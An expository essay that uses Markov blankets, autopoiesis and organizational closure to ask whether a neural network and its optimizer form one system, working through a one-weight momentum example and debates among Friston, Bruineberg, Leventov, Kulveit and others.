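# Is a neural network one system with the optimizer that trains it? Markov blankets, autopoiesis and organizational closure as tests

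## How training changes a network, and what the boundary question asks

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The program computes an output from an input by multiplying and adding, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. A training procedure sets the weights. It starts them at random values, then many times over measures how far an output is from its target and changes the weights slightly to reduce the gap. The part of the procedure that changes the weights is the optimizer.

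The optimizer and the network run together during training, often on the same chips, and each takes the other's output as input. This loop makes it harder to treat the optimizer as a tool that works on the network from outside. Biologists and philosophers have studied similar loops and have criteria for where a system ends and its surroundings begin. The free-energy principle, a theory of self-organization that began in neuroscience with Karl Friston, supplies a statistical criterion, the Markov blanket. Enactivism, a school of cognitive science that starts from how living things keep themselves going, supplies autopoiesis (roughly, self-production) and organizational closure (roughly, mutual dependence among a system's processes). The boundary question is whether these criteria put the optimizer inside the same system as the network. "Network" here means the weights and the activations that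 follow from them, but not the procedure that changes the weights.

### One step of training

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) walk through a training step with the phrase "Elephants don't play". Their example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words). In the forward pass, the network assigns each token a probability of coming next. Early in training the weights are close to random, so the most probable next word might be "purple". The target assigns probability 1 to "chess" and 0 to every other token. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's probabilities are from the target.

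Next, in the backward pass, backpropagation starts from the loss and works back through the layers, computing a gradient for each weight. The gradient measures how much the loss would change for a small change in that weight. The optimizer uses these gradients to change the weights, so the next phrase goes through a slightly different network. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.

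People often use "backpropagation" for all of this, and Barandiaran and Almendros also describe the backward pass and the weight changes more or less together. For the boundary question, we need to separate the two. Backpropagation computes the gradients but doesn't change the weights. The optimizer then uses a fixed formula, the update rule, to turn the gradients into weight changes. The simplest update rule subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Others also use numbers that the optimizer carries from step to step, called the optimizer state. A common example is momentum, a running sum of past gradients in which the older ones gradually fade. An engineer can swap one optimizer for another without changing backpropagation.

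Once training ends, the weights stay fixed until someone starts another round. When a person types a question into an ordinary chatbot, only the forward pass runs. There is no target to compare the answer with, so there is no loss or gradient, and no optimizer runs. Only the text itself carries over from one word to the next, by going back in as input. Providers update deployed language models centrally every few weeks to months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), rather than after each exchange with a user.

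Some methods keep changing a network's weights after deployment. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a way to update a subset of a language model's weights while the model is in use, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats learning after deployment as a separate category. An ordinary deployed network, though, has no running optimizer to include in the system or leave out, so the boundary question is about training.

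### A network with one weight

Nobody can check a boundary by hand in a network with 175 billion weights, so the following invented example uses a network with one weight, where the check is easy.

The network has a single weight w. Its input x is either +1 or −1, and its output is wx. The target is y = 2x plus random noise with variance 1, so the best weight is 2. The loss is ½(wx − y)². Backpropagation has only one layer to get through, and it gives the gradient

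g = (wx − y)x

The optimizer carries one number between steps, the momentum m, and its update rule has two lines:

m(t+1) = 0.9 m(t) − 0.1 g(t)

w(t+1) = w(t) + m(t+1)

With the noise set to zero, w and m both start at 0. If the first input is +1, the output is 0, the target is 2, the loss is 2 and the gradient is −2. (An input of −1 would give the same gradient, because the output, the target and x would all change sign.) The momentum and the weight both become 0.2. On the second step, the gradient is 0.2 − 2 = −1.8, the momentum becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36, and the weight becomes 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.56.

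Half of that second change comes from the new gradient, and half carries over from the first step. An optimizer without momentum, given the same two gradients, would have reached only 0.38. So the gradient alone does not determine the weight change, which is the practical reason for distinguishing backpropagation from the optimizer.

The weight passes 2 on the fifth step and lands at about 2.06. The gradient is now slightly positive, so an optimizer without momentum would lower the weight, but the leftover momentum raises it to about 2.51 on the sixth step. The weight then swings back and eventually settles at 2. Predicting the next weight therefore requires m as well as w and the next example. With the noise switched back on, the weight never settles. Since x² = 1, the gradient is (w − 2) minus the noise times x, so even at w = 2 nearly every example pushes the weight a little one way or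 the other.

The weight w and the output wx belong to the network, and the momentum m and the update rule belong to the optimizer. The loss and the gradient are harder to assign, because computing them requires both the network's output and a target from the data. A candidate system is a set of parts that we test to see whether they form one system. There is more than one defensible way to choose the parts of the larger candidate, which includes both the network and its optimizer.

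### A bacterium and the three criteria

A bacterium is the standard example in this literature. Barandiaran and Almendros describe one that swims toward higher concentrations of sugar. Its metabolism makes its own chemical components and the membrane that separates them from the water outside. The metabolism works only as long as the membrane stops those components from dispersing.

Start with the membrane as a boundary. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term "Markov blanket" in 1988, for graphs in which arrows show which variables influence which. In such a graph, the blanket of a variable consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children, and its children's other parents. Once the values of all these are known, nothing else in the graph adds any information about the variable. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, applied the idea to physical things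 and proposed that the surface of a cell may be a Markov blanket between what is inside the cell and what is outside. If i stands for the internal states, e for the external states and b for the blanket, the condition is

p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) p(e | b)

Inside and outside are statistically independent given the blanket. Someone who already knew the full state of the bacterium's membrane, receptors and flagella would learn nothing more about its interior by measuring the sugar in the water. This condition applies to states at a single moment. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) instead defines the boundary over whole stretches of time. Friston's example of something with no blanket is a candle flame, because the gas molecules streaming off it destroy any pattern of interactions almost as soon as the pattern forms.

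The blanket has two parts, sensory states and active states. External states, those of the surroundings, affect the sensory states, which affect the internal states behind the blanket. Internal states affect the active states, which in turn affect the external states. Friston also requires that internal states not influence sensory states and that external states not influence active states. In the bacterium's case, the surrounding sugar affects its receptors, which affect its internal chemistry, which affects its flagella (the whip-like tails it swims with). Their movement then changes how much sugar surrounds it.

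The definitions sort states by direction of influence, and a bacterium's parts can be assigned to them in more than one way. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) puts the membrane and flagella in the blanket and the cytoplasm and ribosomes inside it. (It also lists a nucleus, which bacteria lack.) *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) identifies the active states of a bacillus as protein filaments just beneath the membrane. Millidge and colleagues also point out that the mathematics is completely symmetrical. Every equation still holds if the labels "internal" and "external" are swapped, so the environment is just as much a system, with the bacterium as its surroundings. A Markov blanket can therefore show that a boundary exists, but not which side of it is the organism.

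Autopoiesis does distinguish the system from its surroundings. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word in the early 1970s for a system that produces its own components and its own boundary. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) illustrated the idea with a computer simulation of a minimal case. By this test, a bacterium is a system because it builds its own membrane, while the water around it is not, because it doesn't produce itself. The production also has to continue, since a cell that stops maintaining its boundary decays and dissipates into its surroundings (*Multiscale integration*).

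Organizational closure is a more general notion than autopoiesis and goes back to Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979). *Closure, causal* (Mossio, 2013) quotes the definition, which requires that the processes form a network in which each depends on others for its own generation, and that together they make up a recognizable unit. In a bacterium, the reactions that build the membrane need enzymes, and the enzymes need a membrane to stay concentrated enough to work. "Closure" is a slightly unfortunate word because it describes only this circular dependence, while the bacterium still takes in sugar and expels waste. Autopoiesis is the special case in which the dependence consists of material production at the molecular level. Mossio warns that biologists have not agreed on a single definition of closure, and that Varela's own wording shifted over the years.

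All three criteria give the same answer for a bacterium, so people who study bacteria have little reason to choose between them. Friston argues that the other two follow from having a Markov blanket, because a system with a blanket and stable long-run statistics will appear to maintain its own integrity, which he calls a simple form of autopoiesis. This is probably not enough for autopoiesis in Maturana and Varela's sense; if it were, one test would do. In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, including Friston, concede that their formulation also covers coupled pendulums, which few people would call autonomous and which do not produce themselves. A system can therefore have a statistical boundary without producing itself, and a network in training might be such a system.

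### Where the error signal belongs

The boundary matters because it bears on whether the error signal counts as the network's own standard. A bacterium has something like a standard of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that some chemicals are good for it and others bad, and that the way the bacterium makes and maintains itself determines which. The nearest thing in a neural network is the loss, which they call "completely extrinsic to the operations of the system". They count this among their reasons for denying that large language models are agents.

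What counts as extrinsic depends on what the system is, and just before making this claim the same paper admits that this is difficult to say for GPT. The system could be the input on its way through the calculation, the blocks of operations that transform it, or the hardware underneath. The paper does not list the optimizer. If the system is the network alone, the claim looks right, because the one-weight network computes wx whether or not anything compares the result with 2x, and in deployment nothing does. If the system also includes the optimizer and the calculation of the loss, the error of −1.8 on the second step arises inside it, partly from its own output, and goes on to change another part of it. Training is then a system correcting itself rather than one system correcting another, though the targets still come from outside.

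Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that engineers wrote the formula ½(wx − y)², or its equivalent for GPT-3, that people wrote the text that serves as the target, and that redrawing the boundary doesn't change this. That seems correct, but it concerns where the standard came from. A thermostat is part of a house's heating system even if the previous owner chose the temperature. Whether the error signal is part of the trained system depends instead on which of the parts that compute and apply it are inside the boundary.

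## Choosing the candidate system and the time scale

Take the one-weight network after its first training step, when the weight w and the momentum m are both 0.2, and ask whether m makes any difference to the network. During the next forward pass it makes none: for an input of +1, the output is 0.2 whatever m is. Over the next update it matters a lot, because half of the change in w is leftover momentum. Over a whole noise-free training run it makes no difference again, since w settles at 2 either way. (That last result depends on there being a single best weight. A large network could well end up somewhere else.)

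Before applying any test, we have to choose a time period and list the system's parts. Without a time period, nobody can say whether the network depends on the optimizer. The list of parts determines whether the gradient comes from inside or outside the system.

### Four candidates and four time scales

Candidate A is the network in the sense used so far, the weights and activations. In the one-weight example, that means w and wx.

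Candidate B adds the gradient computation and the optimizer state, so it also contains g and m, the changing numbers that carry training from one step to the next. B includes the momentum but not the formula that uses it, because a Markov blanket is a claim about variables and the formula never changes. The optimizer state is also large, since momentum takes one number per weight and a network the size of GPT-3 would need 175 billion of them.

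Candidate C adds the update rule, the loss function, the data supply and the hardware. The parts in B do nothing by themselves, since g and m change w only when a chip runs the update rule. Anyone who asks what produces or maintains the system's parts therefore needs C.

Candidate D is a succession of models together with their developers, such as the models from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and the people at OpenAI who built them.

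The four time scales differ in what has time to change:

| Time scale | What changes in the one-weight example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | the output wx | w, m and the update rule |
| One update | g, m and w | the update rule and the loss function |
| One training run | w moves from 0 to about 2; m swings and dies away if there is no noise | the update rule, the loss function and the source of the examples |
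| Successive models | possibly everything, including the 0.9 and 0.1 in the update rule | whatever the developers decide to keep |

Four candidates and four time scales give sixteen combinations, but many are useless. For example, there is no point in pairing the developers with a single forward pass, because nothing about them changes during it. More than one of the useful combinations might pass the same test. According to *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, a paper on the free-energy principle, where to draw the boundaries depends on the question, and any living organism has nested Markov blankets.

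### What adapts when actions have different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) faced the same two choices while working out how to find the agents in a system by experiment. By their criterion, an agent would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

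In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. Because of ice, it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, and the mouse has enough trials to find out, it switches to the left. To check why, the experimenter then cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position. The choice no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, so a mouse that was choosing for the sake of the cheese should stop responding to where the cheese is.

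If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent by this criterion. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Most learned policies would change only if someone retrained them, so the training process is an agent and the frozen policy usually isn't.

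The one-weight network behaves as they describe. Suppose it has finished training at w = 2, with m = 0, and the target then changes from 2x to −2x. This changes how its output affects the loss. If the weight is frozen, the network still outputs 2x. If the optimizer is running, the weight moves toward −2, but the first update takes it only to 1.6, so the network's output is still close to the old one. Kenton and colleagues measure a policy after learning has converged, so they are working at the time scale of a training run.

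"Creation process" covers two candidates here, though. The reinforcement-learning process is roughly C, since the update rule can adapt the policy without anyone intervening. The thermostat has no update rule, so its creation process has to include its designers and is much closer to D.

We can't use the method to choose between these candidates, because the modeller has to supply the variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss actor-critic learning, in which one part, the actor, picks actions using reward predictions from another, the critic. With all the variables in the model, their method finds two agents, because the actor's objective is a high score from the critic and the critic's is an accurate prediction. With a coarser set of variables, it finds only one. They consider both descriptions accurate.

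The method can also merge agents by mistake. When a human and a robot share one objective, it assigns all the decisions to a single agent, an error that Kenton and colleagues hope to fix. Similarly, we shouldn't call a network and its optimizer one system just because they share a loss. Even if the method identified agents correctly, that wouldn't settle the system's boundary. For example, a thermostat and its designers adapt together, but that doesn't make them one system by any of the three criteria.

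### Leventov's two claims

In *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, Leventov (2022) argues that Kenton and colleagues should have gone further and considered whole lines of models together with their creators. He starts from the free-energy principle, under which nearly anything with a Markov blanket is an agent, so he accepts single networks, the chips they run on and lines of models as agents. But he finds it most productive to treat a line of models and its developers together, and he counts the developers' beliefs among the line's internal states. He grants that treating each model and its creation separately is formally correct, but finds it as counterintuitive as saying that a person stops existing at night and a new one wakes up in the morning.

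The comparison with sleep works better for some steps in a line of models than for others. A sleeper wakes up with the same brain, and a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a narrower purpose) also starts from its predecessor's weights. A model trained from random weights inherits designs, data and its developers' experience, but no weights.

In the same essay, Leventov argues that a network cannot find its training loss surprising, because the loss calculation and backpropagation happen "externally", while the network itself is not computing. This is compatible with his preference for a unit that contains the whole training process, since backpropagation can be outside A and inside D.

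The weaker part is "not computing". In a network with several layers, backpropagation reuses the activations from the forward pass and multiplies the error by many of the same weights. Even in the one-weight network, the gradient (wx − y)x contains the network's output. Someone who prefers B could fairly say that the network is still computing, only backwards. Leventov can choose A, but backpropagation is then external because of that choice, so he can't also use the fact that it is external as evidence for where the boundary lies.

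### Training as perception

Leventov's later paper with Kulveit and von Stengel, *Predictive Minds* (2023), divides up the same process differently. It describes language models in terms of active inference, a theory closely tied to the free-energy principle. The theory holds that living things reduce the gap between what they predict and what they sense, either by changing their internal model or by acting on the world. The paper likens training to perception, and training text to sensory input. It counts a model's outputs as active states because people post them online, carry out the plans in them, feed them into other software and pick up ideas from them. Some of the results end up in new text, which developers can use for training.

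On this account, a language model mainly lacks a fast loop from action back to perception. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once. As of 2023, developers trained a new generation of a language model about once a year, and what the old model had done mostly didn't affect the new one's training.

Perception in this sense means that prediction errors change the model. The optimizer makes that change and is outside A, so the comparison with perception works only if the system includes the updating. That points to C at least. The loop also passes from one model to the next, since one network produces the text and its successor trains on it. Kulveit and colleagues recognize this difficulty and require successive models to be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another. The system they describe as perceiving and acting is therefore close to D over successive models, whereas Leventov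 meant A when he placed backpropagation outside the network.

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 interview, Filan objected that the loop might already be closed, since a language model produces a word, takes it back in as input and responds to it. Kulveit agreed that the loop is closed within a conversation, but said that this doesn't feed into how the model is updated. He compared it to having a short-term memory that never gets stored. Both were right about different time scales, since Filan's loop runs from one forward pass to the next and Kulveit's runs from deployment back to training.

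Kulveit and colleagues expected commercial pressure to tighten the slow loop, and described three routes. In the loosest, a model's outputs reach the web and get past the people who filter the next model's training data. In the interview, Kulveit said this loop was already running, slowly and imprecisely, citing as evidence that other companies' language models often misidentified themselves as ChatGPT. If this loop is the explanation, it went from OpenAI's models into another company's, so even D doesn't contain all of it. How much gets through depends on the people who select the data. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, still describe the main training regime as one in which the learner doesn't gather its own data.

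A more direct route is to fine-tune a model on its conversations with users. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, expect fine-tuning through human feedback to play a part in future systems. In *Grounded world models*, Pezzulo and colleagues describe an interactive stage that can follow the main training and is typically much shorter. This only partly matches what Kulveit and colleagues wanted, which was feedback from what a model did after deployment. They had already set aside feedback that it gets during training. But the interval between updates needn't be a year. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* put it at weeks to months in 2026, although such an update need not include any conversations or produce a new generation of model.

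The most direct route from a model's outputs back to its weights is continuous online learning, in which those outputs and users' replies update the model directly. In 2026 this was still mostly missing. Pezzulo and colleagues list continual learning among the unsolved problems of systems that act in the physical world, and they don't find "truly active" or continual learning in current generative training. *In-Place Test-Time Training* updates some of a model's weights during use, which is part of what continuous online learning requires. The error signal would also have to come from the model's own outputs and people's reactions to them.

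### Is passive training a difference in kind?

Kulveit and colleagues were partly answering *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024), which they had read before publication. Pezzulo, Parr and their co-authors, who include Friston, argue that living things and generative AI acquire their models in fundamentally different ways. An organism's model has to predict and control how its own actions will affect its senses, so the organism constantly tests the model by intervening in the world. They consider this testing essential for genuine understanding, and a system that only absorbs data doesn't do it.

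In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston contrast organisms with generative models over five time scales. At the shortest, an action such as an eye movement typically precedes a sensation. Over longer periods, organisms act to meet their needs, choose the experiences they learn from, and alter their surroundings together with others. Over the longest, evolution shapes the structures they learn with. The three argue that organisms take an active part at every scale, whereas a generative model can't even select its training data.

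These scales don't correspond exactly to those of a network. The 2026 paper describes an experiment in which researchers held a *C. elegans* worm still while recording 109 of its neurons. The neurons still ran through the patterns that go with moving forward, reversing and turning. Evolution gave the worm's nervous system something like a model of its own movements, while a network starts from random weights. A training run therefore has to do some of what evolution did for the worm and some of what the worm's own learning does. Comparing a run with a single life makes the network look less like an organism than it may be, while comparing it with evolution makes the network look too much like one, because evolution doesn't happen to a single organism.

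Kulveit and colleagues reply that the passivity of language models is a matter of degree and may mostly disappear as the loop tightens. Part of this dispute is about which candidate system is meant. The people who select the training data are outside A, B and C but inside D, which is a line of models together with its developers. D does choose what to read, run experiments and react to the results, but it can do so because it contains people. This does little to answer Pezzulo and colleagues, whose objection still holds for the candidates without people in them.

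The rest is an empirical question of whether a network that learned mostly from fixed text, and acquired the loop late, would end up with the same kind of model as an organism that had the loop from the start. Neither side has an experiment that settles it. In the interview, Kulveit guessed that it would be hard to learn causality well at the end if most of the training lacked the loop. He called the guess "super speculative", but it is closer to the position of Pezzulo and his co-authors than *Predictive Minds* is.

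### What speaks for each candidate

The case for A is that it can be separated from the others. Engineers copy the weights, run them on different chips and deploy them without any optimizer. If "the system" means whatever answers a user's question, A is the natural choice. But A is a poor unit for describing training, because w and the next example aren't enough to predict the next w.

B fixes this because, given the update rule, w, m and the next example determine the next w and m without any information from earlier in the run. Engineers save the optimizer state along with the weights for the same reason when they want to be able to resume an interrupted run. B's weakness is that it consists only of numbers, which something outside B has to update.

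C includes what does the updating, but its boundary is hard to draw. The chips need electricity and cooling, and they may run an unrelated job an hour later. The data supply leads back to the people who wrote the text. Someone has to choose a boundary, and a test result that depends on that choice is of little use.

Choosing D lets us explain why the loss and the data are what they are, but D passes the tests too easily. A toaster company would redesign its toasters if people switched to thicker bread, so a line of toasters together with its manufacturer also adapts in Kenton and colleagues' sense, but we would conclude nothing about the toaster from that. The developers in D are already living systems, so any test of D would also detect their self-production and mutual dependence. The boundary between models and developers can also move, since a model may write some of the training code.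 The useful comparison for deciding whether the optimizer belongs with the network is A against B and C, over one update or one training run.

### Switching systems in mid-argument

Probably the most common error in this area is to start an argument with one candidate or time scale and finish it with another. For example, someone might argue that a neural network learns from its mistakes, that a chatbot is a neural network, and that a chatbot therefore learns from its mistakes. The first premise is true of C over a training run, but the conclusion is about A over a few forward passes, during which the weights don't change. People make the same error in reverse when they argue that training can't be adaptive because a deployed model is frozen.

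Careful writers also switch between systems within an argument. Leventov holds that networks plan during training, though not in deployment outside a chat session, because changes to their weights affect how well they do later, and so how developers will use them. But he also puts backpropagation outside the network. If the weight changes come from outside, any planning belongs to whatever makes them, which is C or D. His argument needs A to plan and something larger to change the weights.

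Stating the candidate system and the time scale in each premise is tedious but easy, and it prevents this mistake. For example, "C corrects its errors over a training run" and "A is what remains of C in deployment" are both true, but they clearly don't imply "A corrects its errors in deployment".

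## Reading a Markov blanket off the graph of a training run

Pearl's rule for finding a Markov blanket (parents, children and the children's other parents) only works on a graph in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start. A graph of training with a single node for each variable breaks this condition, because the weight affects the gradient and the gradient affects the weight. The usual solution is to treat each variable at each step as a separate variable. The weight at step 5 then affects the gradient at step 5, which affects the weight at step 6, and nothing affects an earlier step.

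No one seems to have published this calculation for a network and its optimizer. For the one-weight network, it is short enough to check by hand.

### Drawing the arrows

We draw an arrow from each variable to whatever depends on it directly:

- from w(t), x(t) and y(t) to the gradient g(t)
- from m(t) and g(t) to m(t+1)
- from w(t) and m(t+1) to w(t+1)
- from x(t) and the noise n(t) to the target y(t)

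For now, the network's output w(t)x(t) has no place of its own in the graph and just counts as part of computing the gradient.

The parents of w(t) are w(t−1) and m(t), and its children are g(t) and w(t+1). The other parents of g(t) are x(t) and y(t), and the other parent of w(t+1) is m(t+1). These seven nodes form the Markov blanket of w(t).

x(t) and y(t) are on the list, even though neither affects w(t), because they help us work out w(t) once we know the gradient. Since x is always +1 or −1, the gradient equals w − xy. If we know only that the gradient is −1.8, we can't tell whether the weight is low or the target is unusually far from zero. If we then learn that xy is 2, the weight must be 0.2.

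This is the blanket of the weight at one step. For a whole training run, we put every w inside and apply the same rule to all of them together, and we can do the same with larger sets:

| What we put inside | Blanket | Where the momentum is |
|---|---|---|
| every w | every m, g, x and y | in the blanket |
| every w and m | every g, x and y | inside |
| every w, m and g (candidate B) | every x and y | inside |

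The starting value of m is an exception in the first row, but it is fixed at 0 and carries no information. The noise is outside in all three cases. If we had left it out of the graph, the blanket in the first row would have contained everything except the weights, leaving nothing to separate them from.

So the network has a blanket both with and without the optimizer, and we can't choose between the two candidates by checking for one. This check is of little use in general, because the rule gives a blanket for any set of variables. Even the weight at step 3 and the momentum at step 40, which nobody would call a system, have a joint blanket of thirteen variables.

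### Smaller blankets

The table also makes the blankets look more definite than they are. Pearl's rule always gives a set that is large enough to separate the inside from the outside, but sometimes a smaller set would do. Here it would, because the updates are deterministic once the data are given. In the noise-free run from earlier, we can recover the weight after the second step, w(2), in three ways:

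- w(1) + m(2) = 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.56
- w(3) − m(3) = 1.028 − 0.468 = 0.56
- g(2) + x(2)y(2) = −1.44 + 2 = 0.56

The same three formulas work with noisy targets. Each uses a different set of variables, and each set is a blanket by itself because it determines w(2) exactly, so the other variables can't add any information about it. With noisy targets we can't drop a variable from any of the three sets, so they are all minimal, yet they have no variable in common. A minimal blanket is guaranteed to be unique if every combination of values is possible, but a deterministic update rule makes most combinations impossible.

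The ambiguity gets worse over a whole run. Since w and m both start at 0, the momentum values alone determine every weight, as do the gradients alone or the inputs and targets alone. The optimizer state is the boundary if we choose the momentum values as the blanket of the weights, but it is outside the boundary, with the noise, if we choose the inputs and targets.

We could remove the ambiguity by adding random noise to the calculations of g, m and w, so that none of the three formulas would give the weight exactly. If the noise were normally distributed and the same size in each, the best estimate of w(t) from everything else would be the average of the three formulas' results. That average uses all seven variables in the original blanket, so none of them would be redundant. But a blanket that depends on adding noise to the program is a rather fragile basis for saying where a system ends.

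### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Pearl's rule is meant to help people work out which variables they can ignore, so none of this is a defect in it. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues call a blanket used this way a Pearl blanket, and contrast it with a Friston blanket, which is supposed to be a real boundary between a thing and its surroundings. They say that researchers on the free-energy principle find a Pearl blanket in a model and then treat it as a Friston blanket, drawing conclusions about where an organism or a mind really ends. Those conclusions, they argue, need extra philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply.

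Their main example is the simulation in Friston's *Life as we know it*. Particles move in a thick fluid, with short-range forces between them, and a third of the particles can't affect the others electrochemically. After the particles have settled into a blob, Friston draws a graph of which ones affect which. He labels the eight most densely connected ones "internal" and finds their blanket by Pearl's rule. The blanket particles surround the internal ones like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the graph includes the electrochemical forces but omits the Newtonian ones without explanation. They also point out that Friston had to choose the internal particles before he could find their blanket, so the blanket can't be what made them internal.

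The second objection applies directly to training, since the momentum changed places in the table only when we changed what we counted as inside. The objection about the graph is weaker here, because the arrows in our graph come from the update rule, whereas Friston had to decide which forces mattered. Williams (2022), in *Markov blankets: Realism and our ontological commitments*, argues that anyone who takes blankets to be real must explain how the formal model maps onto the physical thing. For a training run that is fairly easy, because each variable is a number in a computer's memory and the arrows follow the program's instructions.

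Even so, we had to choose which variables to list. If we give the output w(t)x(t) its own place in the graph, it becomes a child of w(t) and a parent of g(t). The output then replaces the gradient and the target in the blanket of w(t), which now has six members instead of seven, though the program hasn't changed. Bruineberg and colleagues make the same point about the knee-jerk reflex. A simple graph has an arrow from the doctor's hammer to the neurons in the spine, but the hammer actually hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal. We can always find a closer cause, so what counts as the boundary depends on how much detail we include.

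They also use the reflex to show what is wrong with treating the other parents of a node's children as part of an organism's boundary. Both the doctor's hammer and the patient's brain can make the spinal neurons fire, so if the brain's command is the internal state, the hammer is in its blanket, even though it isn't part of the patient. Similarly, the target y(t) is in the weight's blanket because the two jointly determine the gradient, but it comes from the data, and it would be strange to call it part of the network's surface.

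### The replies

In *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, a commentary on the article, Friston (2022) denies that there are two kinds of blanket. He considers both to be ordinary Markov blankets, one in a static model and the other in a system that changes over time. He says he does use them to model the actual boundaries of living things. He accepts that no blanket is privileged, but doesn't think that makes them arbitrary. So he could grant that the weights have one blanket and that the weights and momentum together have another, with one system nested in the other like a cell in an organism. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help decide whether the optimizer belongs with the network.

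Friston gives the present as an example of an ordinary blanket, since it separates the past from the future. Training has a blanket like this too, as long as the examples are independent of one another. It consists of the current w and m, which engineers save in case a run is interrupted. In their response, Bruineberg and his co-authors quote a technical paper by Friston and two colleagues, according to which blankets between past and future are not blankets of the steady state, the kind the theory needs. The theory also restricts which parts may influence which. Bruineberg and his co-authors conclude that a Friston blanket is a Pearl blanket plus several substantial assumptions. The saved w and m support this conclusion, because they separate earlier training from later training but aren't the surface of anything.

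Other commentators defend positions in between. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) replaces the sharp distinction with a continuum from blankets as tools to blankets as real boundaries. Bruineberg and his co-authors are sympathetic, but add that people can also use a Pearl blanket, which is only a tool, to find real features of the world. *Bayesian realism and structural representation* (Kiefer and Hohwy) defends realism by appealing to structural realism, roughly the view that a successful model captures the real structure of its subject. For a training run, realism is plausible about the arrows, because the program computes the next weight from the momentum. It is less plausible about the line we draw around some of the variables, since the program would run the same way if we drew it elsewhere.

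Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, accept the distinction but think that both sides infer blankets too quickly from a system's connections. In the linear systems with loops that they analyzed, inside and outside usually weren't independent at a single moment, even given the state of the physical interface between them. The one-weight network is also linear and has a loop, so the blankets in the table, which cover whole histories, don't guarantee a blanket at any one moment. Checking for one requires the steady-state probabilities.

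### Can a blanket show where a mind ends?

Philosophers have had a version of the optimizer problem for decades. According to the extended mind thesis, a person's mind sometimes includes things outside the body, such as a notebook they rely on for memory. Momentum is a bit like the notebook, since the optimizer stores it outside the weights and uses it at every update.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, propose Markov blankets as the way to settle such cases. In a passage quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues, they claim that this criterion "avoids begging the question in the extended mind debate". Facchin argues in *Extended predictive minds* that it does beg the question. On the usual account, the blanket is the boundary of the organism. According to the extended mind thesis, parts of the mind lie outside that boundary, so anyone who assumes that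 the blanket is also the edge of the mind has already rejected the thesis. They could try to prove that the mind stops where the organism does, but that proof would settle the matter without the blanket.

Facchin grants for the sake of argument that blankets are real boundaries, so his objection would hold even if Friston were right in his dispute with Bruineberg and colleagues. He believes that minds extend beyond the body, but he objects to how blankets settle the question rather than to the answer they give. They make the opposite view true by definition, because "internal" just means whatever the blanket surrounds. In his commentary, *There is no "inference within a model"*, he adds that the method is circular, since we have to pick out a system's variables before we can find their blanket.

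One possible defence is that blankets are nested, so there could be one around the person and another around the person and the notebook. This avoids ruling out extended minds from the start, but we would still need to know which blanket is the mind's. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's own commentary suggests an answer. It describes Friston blankets as an interpretation of the formalism meant to describe autopoietic processes, so the relevant blanket would be the one that the system itself produces and maintains. This criterion is sensible, but it comes from autopoiesis rather than from the blankets themselves. To apply it to a network and its optimizer, we would have to find out what produces what, and the graph of a training run shows only which numbers depend on which other numbers.

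### Measuring the leaks

Every set of variables has a blanket, but some boundaries might be better than others. Critch proposes a way to measure how good a boundary is in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, part of a series on boundaries of living systems and their use in AI safety. He divides the world into four parts: the viscera V (the interior), the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. The viscera mainly control the active boundary, and the environment mainly controls the passive one. The parts needn't be separate regions of space, which makes the definition easier to apply to software.

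Critch then measures how much information gets past the boundary. Infiltration is the information that the environment provides about the next state of the interior and active boundary, for someone who already knows the current state of the interior and both boundaries. With a prime for the next step, that is the conditional mutual information

I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration, the reverse of infiltration, measures how much the interior reveals about the next state of the passive boundary and environment, beyond what their current state already reveals. If infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, the boundary is perfect. Critch expects real boundaries to be approximate, so he calls the result an approximate directed Markov blanket. A living system must also make decisions that maintain the boundary, which neither quantity measures.

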